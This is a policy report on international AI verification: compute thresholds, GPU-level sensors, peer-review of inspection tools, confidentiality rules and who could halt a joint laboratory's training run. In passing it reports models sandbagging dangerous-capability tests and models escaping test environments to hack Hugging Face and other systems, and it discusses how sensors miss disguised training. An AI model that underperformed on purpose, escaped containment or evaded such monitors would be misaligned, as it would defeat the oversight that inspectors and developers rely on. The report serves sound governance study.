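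The US government lost little by giving reactor development to ERDA, because American utilities still needed licences regardless of who funded the research. In an international agreement, however, help with the technology may persuade a state to accept inspectors, as with the IAEA. Taking that help out of the auditing agency would remove a conflict of interest, but the agreement would then need another way to make the benefits depend on accepting audits.

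The lesson about expertise applies more easily to an international agency, though the agency would find it harder to hire outside help. The NRC could have experiments done in its own government's laboratories, but an international agency would have none to use unless its members built them.

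## How research becomes an inspection method

An international auditing agency without laboratories would have to get its inspection methods from the research body, member states or companies. Some AI verification tools already work in a laboratory. But before inspectors can accuse a state of cheating based on an instrument reading, several groups with different interests must contribute, and most of them would be outside the agency.

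### From a sign of risk to an inspection

A rule that developers must declare any training run above 10^26 operations relies on a measurable sign of danger, in this case computation. The research body would be responsible for finding such signs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for choosing computation: training needs large sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. If researchers never spoke to inspectors, they might choose a better predictor that nobody could check. Computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, for example, would probably track danger more closely, but inspectors would need some of the developer's most valuable secrets to calculate it. Even for raw computation, Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that developers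 reported themselves.

A standards body or a political council then sets a numerical threshold for the sign. Ansari reports that the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is at the threshold today will be at about ten times that level in 20 months. Companies will ask for a higher threshold, while researchers who see algorithms improving will want a lower one.

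Inspectors have a different worry, which is whether they can find the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold comes down. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (an assumed figure), 10,000 chips need

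10^26 / (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about nine and a half months, for a run at the threshold. If the council lowered the threshold to 10^25, a site with 1,000 chips could break the rule in the same time. A council that listened only to researchers could easily adopt a rule that the agency had no way of policing.

Engineers at the research body or a contractor then build an instrument. For example, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Kimpson fitted a model only to permitted activity (answering users' requests or sitting idle) so that anything else would stand out. The model flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in several ways. Running continuously, it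 caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

An engineer might be happy with a sensor that gives one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but an inspector with one on each of 10,000 chips would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, and a real system would presumably combine signals from chips doing the same job. Unless the agency tells the engineers how many alarms it can investigate, they may spend their time making the sensor faster instead of reducing its false alarms.

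Rival states would then examine the instrument, each fearing that the other had hidden a flaw in it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses this problem for a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and report on what the chip does. Experts from all sides could review an existing design and ask why each choice was made, or they could design a new one together. If they trusted each other too little for that, each bloc could build its own processor, and the device would lock if the two outputs differed. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors. Aarne and Petrie expect that very suspicious states may reject any design they did not help make. A research body that brings in rivals only at the end may therefore have to start again.

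The auditing agency's inspectors need to understand how the instrument fails when they use it. Kimpson's sensor depends on reference recordings of permitted work, which inspectors would make on the operator's chips. If they leave out one kind of permitted work, the sensor usually raises alarms almost constantly, so they will notice the mistake. But when the recordings used to fit the model and those used to set the alarm level covered different kinds of work, the sensor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. An honest inspector could make this mistake and report that the site was clean. Kimpson suggests running some known training to see whether the alarm goes off, which exposes this mistake but not every kind of bad recording.

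The agency also needs to know what an alarm means. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If inspectors treat every glitch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, and if states can explain away every alarm, cheating becomes safer. Cankaya wants the parties to test for common false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate.

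Unexplained alarms and missed violations should go back to the research body as new problems. The inspection agency will hold most of this information, often under a duty of confidentiality. If the agency shares none of it, researchers will keep improving the instrument against problems they invented themselves. A description of the chip, the workload and the signal would often give researchers enough to work with, without naming the state.

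### Instruments built outside the inspectorate

Seismologists went through most of these steps before there was a nuclear test ban to enforce. They had to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, and official estimates of how well they could do so were sometimes inaccurate. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that after the first American underground test in 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 km away. Scientists objected, and the commission changed the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording in Alaska. The commission developed nuclear weapons, so a test ban would have restricted its work. This gave it a conflict of interest in judging how easily others could detect a test, whether or not that influenced the first figure.

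Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 and discussed a network of up to 170 monitoring posts. The Soviets estimated that 20 ambiguous events of five kilotons or more would need an inspection each year, while the Americans estimated 100. Occasional meetings continued until 1973, when two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such meetings would not produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate.

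The disarmament conference in Geneva created this Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976 and asked it to specify an international monitoring system. The group ran three large tests, mostly using natural earthquakes:

- In 1984, stations exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times and strength of signals, mainly over the World Meteorological Organization's communication links.
- In 1991, they added full recordings of the ground's movement. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data in each of the first two tests.
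- From January 1995 to February 2000, they tried out a prototype of a single international data centre. The plan in 1994 was for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations.

States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, while the third test was still running. According to VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, concluded that scientists can prepare verification before negotiations start, or even without a commitment to start them. The group's formal link to the conference helped because it gave governments a reason to pay for stations as well as send experts. Many of the experts later brought their knowledge to the treaty's verification system when they helped put it into practice.

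AI researchers could copy the permanent mandate and the repeated trials, but they have no equivalent of earthquakes, which seismologists in Moscow and Virginia could both analyse without revealing state secrets. Frontier training runs are commercial secrets, so joint trials would have to use open models or runs made for the purpose, and these may differ from the runs that inspectors care about.

The IAEA gets many of its instruments through Member State Support Programmes, in which governments pay their own laboratories to work on problems the agency has identified. The United States started the first in 1977, and more than 20 states and the European Commission now take part. The Canadian and Swedish programmes, for example, developed a digital camera that detects the faint ultraviolet glow of spent nuclear fuel under water. Inspectors use it to check that the assemblies in a storage pond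 are real spent fuel. Its developers worked to improve on earlier viewers, which had trouble with old, dim fuel.

Canada and Sweden also have spent fuel that the IAEA inspects, so they helped to build an instrument for inspecting their own fuel. The IAEA decides whether to authorise equipment for inspections, so this is tolerable as long as it has the expertise to reject an instrument that does not work. But the arrangement leaves the agency dependent on what governments want to fund.

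The UK and Norway researched how to verify that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead, a task for which no inspectorate existed. The UK had offered to work with other countries on this problem at the 2005 review conference for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It made contact with Norway in 2006, and their research began in 2007, according to the UK government (2012). Hoibraten (2011) describes their work as the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without.

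The two countries worked on how to let inspectors into a sensitive site without showing them everything, and on how to build an information barrier. This device measures a closed container, processes the secret data internally and shows the inspector only an agreed result. Both countries worked on its hardware and software, because the host had to be sure that it would not leak secret data and the inspectors had to be sure that its results were correct.

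The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* describes how British and Norwegian teams negotiated the scope of an inspection and visited the facilities in December 2008. In June 2009, they followed the dismantlement of one imaginary warhead in Norway. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector without nuclear weapons, which let both rehearse the procedure without exposing a real weapon. They swapped roles for another visit in 2010. Playing the other side probably taught each team which demands were unreasonable, but the exercise could not show how a government would behave with real secrets at stake.

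States could rehearse AI inspections in the same way, even before the auditing agency exists. A country with no frontier developer could play the host, using a cluster that trains a small open model, while American and Chinese inspectors tried to verify its declaration.

### How ready the AI methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These are closest to being ready for use, though it is unclear how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress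 on them.

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are also the least mature. Visits to data centres are already possible, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. An agreement on access would therefore not make up for a lack of those tools.

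| Method | What inspectors could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Reliable above about 10 megawatts (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Visits to data centres | What equipment is there | Possible now (Ansari) |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation, if someone talks | Largely ready, but of unclear effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |
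| Timing a chip's replies to known servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term as software (Ansari) |
| Current sensors | Whether known chips are doing undeclared work | Works on one chip (Kimpson) |
| Network taps | Which computations a cluster ran | Technical and security problems remain (Baker and colleagues) |
| Counters built into chips | How much computation each chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread (Ansari) |
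| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a model came from the declared run | Needs research (Ansari) |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari's figures imply five and a half to eight years for counters inside chips. Harack and colleagues' estimate is probably shorter because their scheme does not require a new generation of AI chips. It adds separate monitoring equipment to data centres and analyses the evidence in a data centre that both sides have checked.

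Some of this equipment is now at the pilot stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is using a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to build a system that repeats samples of the declared work and checks whether the results match. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says that leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a device for monitoring a cluster's connections. A demonstration version would cost roughly as much as a small engineering team for a few months, a small fraction of the cost of the data centres it would monitor.

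Export controls might provide practice in verification sooner than a treaty would. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks on exported chips could test mechanisms for later international agreements. They would show whether a location check works on thousands of chips in ordinary use. But a method the United States developed to enforce its own export controls would have a bad reputation in China, however well it worked.

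Nearly all the technical methods apply to chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. They report that the research group Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips but had located facilities housing only about 15% of the total. Epoch was looking only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could locate more. Still, better sensors in declared data centres will not detect a careful cheat who uses a hidden data centre.

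### Research that rivals could share

Rivals are more likely to accept an instrument they developed together, but joint research carries risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four: the work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to sabotage shared tools. They conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than evaluations and shared infrastructure.

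The reasoning about verification is fairly persuasive. A method for confirming how much computation went into a model is of little help in building a better one. The parties can also limit the method to checking agreed claims, as the Open Skies Treaty limits observation flights to certified sensors with a set resolution. Protocols are an even easier case because they mostly contain what everyone already knows.

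A state that helps build an inspection tool could still sabotage it by hiding a way to fool it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Open development would also let outsiders check the work, but a state that found a serious flaw might gain more by keeping it secret than by collecting the reward.

The conclusion is awkward for the pathogen test, an evaluation that involves sensitive knowledge about biological weapons. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation on such tests, but rivals would probably find it easier to build a power sensor together. An international research body that included both the United States and China might therefore develop instruments to measure computation, while a few allied institutes wrote the pathogen test. Chinese engineers would then have examined the sensor that inspectors brought to China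 but not the pathogen test, so a failed test would be much easier to dispute.

Scientists from China and Western countries called for this kind of joint work at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024. They asked for global funds to support independent research on safety and verification. They wanted methods that would let states check developers' test results and, later, the claims of other states. They also asked for international teams to develop the methods and try to break them. Their statement left open who would run the research and who would decide when a method was good enough.

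*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum, considers how to turn governance goals into claims that someone can check. "Train AI responsibly" is too vague to verify, but a sensor could at least contradict the claim that "this cluster ran no training in March". Shih and colleagues discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the mechanisms vary in maturity. They think finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, more testing, and more contact with governments and industry.

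### Who should certify a test

Inventors have to test their own methods, and often do it well. Kimpson published the sensor's silent failures along with its successes. But people who design a test tend to imagine forms of cheating that the test can handle. Kimpson describes two earlier detectors that identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy. When their developers disguised the training, detection fell below 50% for some disguises that were new to the detectors.

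A long run of successes does not solve this. If Kimpson's 188 episodes were a random sample of all attempts to cheat, missing none would put the true miss rate below

1 − 0.05^(1/188) ≈ 1.6%

with 95% confidence. But a state would choose its method after studying the sensor, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts in this way. An inventor can honestly certify that a test caught what the inventor tried, which is less than inspectors need to know.

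Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, asked for exercises in which people try to defeat a whole verification system. The start-up Lucid Computing is now setting up such an exercise with 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. According to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute decides how to attack it. Lucid does not see the attack plan in advance, and both sides agree before testing begins to publish the results, including failures.

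This division is sensible, and the builder can still take part. Lucid's engineers can explain the system and fix what the attackers break, but they can't steer the attackers away from a weak spot. The remaining problem is that one government funds the attackers. A Chinese official would have little reason to accept their verdict on a system for monitoring Chinese data centres, and an American official would have similar doubts about a Chinese team. For a treaty, each major party would need its own team with access to the same system, much as separate centres analysed the seismic data in 1991.

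The auditing agency should then decide whether the instrument is good enough for inspections, because it has to defend the findings. But it has a conflict of interest too. If the agency has promised to start inspections in January and has only one sensor, it will be tempted to approve that sensor whatever the attack team found. The parties could reduce this temptation by agreeing on acceptable rates of missed violations and false alarms before they see any results, and by requiring the agency to publish its reasons if it overrules an attack team. Approvals should also expire, perhaps after a year or two, because new chips and training methods can make a good sensor unreliable.

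Whoever invents a test should not certify it alone, whether that is the research body, a company or the agency's own staff. In the first years there may be too few experts for a full set of rival attack teams. The agency could still follow Lucid's example and have another competent institute write the attack plan, and it could label the approval provisional until the other states have tried to break the test themselves.

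## Access to models and secrets, and inspection of a joint laboratory

Attack teams, inspectors and safety researchers all need access to things that developers would rather keep secret, but not to the same things. Research tends to go faster when many people can check it and build on it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an extremely secretive laboratory but concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint for a European laboratory from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues for involving partner countries early, partly because their scientists would take new techniques home. Inspectors, by contrast, have to ask for records that no other outsider sees and tell almost nobody what they contain.

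### What each body needs to see

The research and auditing bodies have different needs. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a file of them is in effect the model.

| Kind of access | Research body | Auditing agency | Main harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a model | Broad access for many scientists, including outsiders | Unannounced tests, some with the safeguards switched off | Developers learn the test questions |
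| Weights | Open models for most work, a few frontier models in secure rooms | Checks on the developer's premises, without taking a copy | Anyone with a copy can run the model and strip its safeguards |
| Training records | Summaries, plus full records of models built for research | Full records of any run under inspection | Competitors learn how to train a better model |
| Data-centre logs | Samples for building instruments | Continuous records from declared sites | Rivals learn what companies and armed forces use their chips for |

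Inspectors could do most of the pathogen test by querying the model. They would also have to check that the developer had not given them a less dangerous model than the one it sells, but they could do this without taking the weights away. A computer on the developer's premises could calculate a short code from each model's weights, and the codes would match only if the weights were the same. The Noema essay *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* argues that outside auditors should also have enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. Training records might show that the developer had trained the model on questions very like the test's, which queries alone could not prove.

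Both companies and governments can cut off access to a model. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, describes how Anthropic opened its model Claude Mythos 5 to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, on 2 June 2026. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, and it lifted the order on 1 July. Most of an international agency's inspectors would be foreign nationals in any country they visited, so an order like this would have locked them out for almost three weeks. To prevent this, a treaty would have to bind the host government as well as the developer.

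### How leaks could do harm

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of readers. If each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* readers leaks it is

1 − 0.999^*n*

If each person with access independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking secrets, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% for 20 inspectors and about 86% for 2,000 researchers. The 1 in 1,000 figure is made up, and spies would look for the person easiest to compromise, which makes large groups riskier than this calculation implies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also lists harder information security as a possible cost of involving more actors.

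A safety technique can be dangerous if misused. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same abilities out of a smaller model. Researchers might want it because smaller models are easier to understand and contain, but someone who applied it to the largest existing models could make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the laboratory to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from countries that have signed the treaty. If an inspector found such a method in a company's training records and passed it to a research body with forty member states, all of their governments might soon have it.

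Leaks of trade secrets would do a different kind of damage. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point out that leading developers rely mainly on trade secrets because patents would reveal how their methods work. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses most of its value once it is disclosed. A developer that suspected inspectors of passing its methods to researchers would show the inspectors as little as possible, especially if the researchers were building a competing model.

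Some research carries much less risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes putting a team working on verification tools outside the main project, with less stringent security clearances, because its work is less sensitive than the models. The Centre for Future Generations would similarly keep research with dangerous uses in-house and open the rest to partner institutions.

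### Managed access and confidentiality

Chemical plants also have secrets unrelated to treaty compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host protect them through managed access while inspectors settle a compliance question. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, or ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of visiting all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has protected in these ways is unrelated to the alleged violation.

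The convention also has a Confidentiality Annex, which requires staff to sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A special commission can consider breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. But the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable secret could not expect compensation from the organisation. AI developers would probably want better terms.

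Random selection would work well for AI if inspectors sampled the right thing. Suppose a data centre ran 1,000 jobs last year and one was a forbidden training run. Inspectors who examined 50 jobs at random would have only a 5% chance of finding it. But if the run occupied the cluster for 90 days, and they examined everything the cluster did on 10 random days, their chance would be about

1 − (275/365)^10 ≈ 94%

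They would also see less than 3% of the year's legitimate work. This assumes the logs are genuine, which depends on the verification methods in the previous section.

Limiting inspectors to a yes-or-no answer would work less well for AI models than for chemical samples. A model may detect that it is being tested for dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly, which Hastings-Woodhouse notes could undermine testing before release. An inspector who sees only "pass" can't look for signs of this. The host could reasonably hide the training method, but inspectors would need the model's full answers to the pathogen test.

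The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, restricts who may read the results of inspections. The agency may give them to its Board, and to staff who need them for safeguards work, but only as far as necessary. It can publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. A state can also insist that inspectors study especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as the information remains available for them to re-examine there. The same on-site arrangement would suit AI model weights and complete training records.

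A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access and allows managed access to protect commercial secrets. Managed access must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the site. An AI treaty would need a similar limit, because otherwise a developer could declare everything relevant a trade secret.

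Under rules like the IAEA's, a merger would give researchers little extra access. Safety researchers do not need a developer's training records for inspection work, so they would not get them even if they worked in the same building as the inspectors. Confidentiality is therefore a strong argument for separate files and computer systems, but a weaker one for separate organisations. Separate organisations would still help to reassure developers, and would let the research body admit many countries without bringing all their scientists into the building where inspectors keep their files.

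### UNSCOM and the hidden antennas

Inspectors can also lose the trust of the inspected through no fault of their own. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for forbidden weapons. By the late 1990s it had cameras and other monitors at more than 300 sites, according to the Washington Post investigation *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999). Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio.

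Gellman reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations. The antennas could intercept the Iraqi army's ordinary communications, most of which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's work. The US government did not tell UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, or his successor, Richard Butler. American officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and decided to go ahead. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians kept taking the stations apart and should have noticed the antennas.

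Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and now it seemed partly right. Butler said privately that if the reports were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Springer wrote in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the charges could strengthen calls to abolish UNSCOM, as Russia already wanted. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, charged that CIA infiltration had fatally compromised the commission, according to the narrator of Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999).

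The exposure probably did more to prevent UNSCOM's return than to cause its removal. Iraq had barred inspectors since the American and British airstrikes of December 1998, and the newspapers didn't publish their main reports until January and March 1999.

That March, a UN panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended that the commission employ its own inspectors wherever possible instead of borrowing experts from governments. According to the Acronym Institute, the panel also said that the relationship with intelligence agencies "should be one-way only", meaning that agencies could give the inspectors information but would get none back. The panel also recommended that inspectors confine their public comments to facts and leave political judgments to the Security Council, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the Iraq war.

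The Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose organisational plan had to take account of the panel's advice. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) later judged that the UN's assessments in the months before the 2003 invasion had been remarkably close to what investigators found afterwards, although UNMOVIC had worked at full strength for only weeks. Inspectors evidently still had enough information to do their job under the stricter rules. Years of earlier inspections helped them, and an AI agency would at first have no such record to build on.

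UNSCOM was used for spying through equipment and technicians that a government had lent it. An AI auditing agency could be used the same way if it took its sensors from a research body whose engineers came from a few powerful states. For example, a device that records traffic inside a Chinese data centre could conceal an antenna. One precaution is for inspectors to bring several identical devices and let the host choose which to install and which to take apart. The agency should also employ the people who install and repair the devices.

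### What researchers may learn from incidents

A one-way rule would be too strict for a research body, which depends on feedback from inspectors. The incidents of July 2026 show what feedback it would need. Models that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also gained access to outside organisations' systems. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that OpenAI had been testing with safeguards down when containment failed, and that Anthropic had misconfigured its environments. Other laboratories had an urgent reason to learn how the models got out, but they did not need a diagram of either company's network.

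An auditing agency could sort its findings by what a reader could do with them:

| Finding | Who receives it, and in what form | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A danger that may still be spreading, such as stolen weights | Affected states and developers, with the details they need to protect themselves | Hours |
| A flaw in a test or sensor | The researchers who maintain it, without the developer's name | Days, with publication once a fix is in use |
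| A mistake that others could repeat, such as a badly sealed test environment | All researchers, as an anonymous account of the causes | Up to 90 days |
| An unresolved suspicion of cheating | The agency's governing board; instrument builders may get a description of the puzzling signal | Until the board has dealt with the case |
| A developer's training method | Nobody outside the inspection team without the developer's consent | Until the developer agrees or the method becomes public |
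| Weapon instructions, or a method that makes models far more capable | A few named specialists with clearances, on the agency's premises | No publication |

These periods are suggestions, not established practice in AI. The 90 days come from software security, where people who find a flaw often give the company about that long to fix it before they publish. Another precedent is the US Defense Department's inspector general, whose findings, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, go to Congress twice a year and must become public within 60 days, except for material that could threaten national security. A fixed deadline is useful because a developer will nearly always have a reason to wait a little longer. The agency could allow extensions but should have to record why.

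Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few frontier developers. If only four companies could have run a certain test, a reader who guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and the type of chip may identify the company. The agency could leave out such details and release several reports together every three months. For an incident as unusual as the one at Hugging Face, the agency would do better to ask the developer to publish an account under its own name.

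Developers might agree to share training methods sooner than expected. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some open models nearly matched closed ones in certain abilities after only three months. A year-old method may be worth little to competitors, though it may also interest safety researchers less.

### Who could stop a joint laboratory

If the research body trains frontier models itself, it becomes one of the facilities that the agency has to inspect. The hardest decision would be whether to stop a training run partway through, when the evidence of danger is incomplete and stopping is expensive. Belfield's proposal for a supervised laboratory leaves this problem mostly open, since the agency would supervise the laboratory at the point when it shares its models.

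Hausenloy and colleagues think that audits after development come too late, because a model could become dangerous during training, so they want constant oversight and a way to abort a run. Their consortium, MAGIC, would be the only institution allowed to train models above a compute threshold (they suggest 10^24 operations). If MAGIC could not prove that a model was safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough, so it would be judging its own proof. They mention a monitoring agency that would check whether developers use the best safety techniques, and say that an auditing mechanism like the IAEA "could be complementary", but they give no outsider the power to stop MAGIC.

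*Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, allows innovation once world leaders and AI experts determine that it would be safe and beneficial. That would put the decision at least partly outside the laboratory, but world leaders could not realistically monitor a training run day to day.

MAGIC's security rules would also hinder inspectors. Scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for revealing classified information. Unless the law made an exception for talking to inspectors, a scientist who reported a dangerous run might be committing a crime. After leaving, scientists could not work on similar AI projects. If that ban covered designing tests, the auditing agency could not hire the people who knew the laboratory best.

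The Centre for Future Generations' proposal would give governments more power. A board of political representatives from the member countries would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions to scale up models. The board could therefore refuse a large run before it began, but the director would manage daily work. The centre describes no emergency procedure for stopping a run, and it says the board would have no "formal external oversight".

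Two expert boards would do the auditing, and the members' board would appoint the first members of both. One, the Scaling and Deployment Board, would help the laboratory's leaders write the safety and security rules, share responsibility for making sure staff follow them, and audit how well this works. It would be outside the executive director's authority, which is valuable. But if the rules turned out to be bad, the board would have to find fault with rules it had helped write.

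Hastings-Woodhouse makes the most detailed proposal, although it is for a project that would belong to the US government alone. Any technical employee who suspected an imminent danger could stop the run through a designated contact, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the halt to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would have the final say on whether to resume. The laboratory would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

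The US President could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the computers would have no connection to outside networks, so the order would have to go through the designated contact. An auditing agency with the legal power to stop a run at a sealed laboratory would likewise need someone in the building to carry out the order, and probably its own inspectors there to confirm it.

Auditing would remain inside this American project, perhaps under a special inspector general. A second team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage and would take no part in managing the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a 1983 report in which the US National Research Council called for a clear conceptual distinction between assessing and managing risks, but did not recommend separate staff because they might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers separate teams that meet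 frequently, because the stakes are so high. That is a reasonable compromise within one project, but both teams would still depend on the government that wanted the model.

In August 2026, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey proposed a partnership that would let mid-sized economies train frontier models together. They argue that members would gain a say in training, oversight and the pace of development, but they do not name an outside auditor or anyone who could stop a training run. An earlier blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, to which both contributed, gives appointed leaders operational autonomy under the oversight of member states. Presumably the leaders could stop a run and the states could replace the leaders, but replacing them would be slow in an emergency.

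A joint laboratory might spread one training run across data centres in several countries. Each host government could shut down the part on its territory, but the other sites might carry on with fewer chips. Inspectors would have to visit several sites and make sure an order to stop reached all of them.

In October 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) published another design, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025). According to a summary by PYMNTS, the paper models the laboratory's operations and decision-making on those of laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and discusses how to prevent leaks and respond to global threats. The summary does not mention who could stop a training run. If the council from the 2024 framework convention also authorised this laboratory's models, it could presumably withdraw its approval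 too.

| Design | Who could stop a run | Is that authority outside the laboratory? | Who would audit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The laboratory | No | Possibly an outside agency, as a complement |
| European laboratory (Centre for Future Generations) | Member states' board before a large run; the director, presumably, during it | No, the board governs the laboratory | Expert boards within the organisation |
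| Joint laboratory (CIGI) | Not stated in the PYMNTS summary; a council if the 2024 framework applies | Yes, if the framework applies | Not stated in the PYMNTS summary |
| US project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Staff briefly, then the expert board; also the President | The President is; the board oversees the project from within | Internal audit team or special inspector general |
| Mid-sized economies (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

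In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body that could slow "frontier development when needed", according to the Future of Life Institute. A joint laboratory should also be subject to such a body, since a government project can be as reckless as a company.

### When the same states run both bodies

The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its proposed European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion in the first three years. Suppose 20 states have paid for a joint laboratory and also govern the agency that audits it. Halfway through an important run, inspectors conclude that the model can help someone make a pathogen. The laboratory's scientists disagree, and a company elsewhere is about to release a similar model. Would the audit make any difference?

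An audit of a joint laboratory would help if the laboratory had been hiding a dangerous result from its governments. The states would then have a strong interest in finding out, much as the US Congress had an interest in the emergency-cooling tests that the Atomic Energy Commission kept from it. An audit would also help if the states disagreed, because the more cautious ones would have evidence that did not come from the laboratory. But if most of them knew about the danger and wanted to carry on, an auditing agency under their control could do little more than object.

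UNMOVIC had a similar weakness, although the Security Council did not run a laboratory. The Washington Institute observed that the Council played a much larger role in managing UNMOVIC than it had with UNSCOM, and that the commission could succeed only with the Council's political support. Governments can also ignore what inspectors find. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former inspector recalls American leaders repeating stories about Iraqi weapons that the inspectors had debunked.

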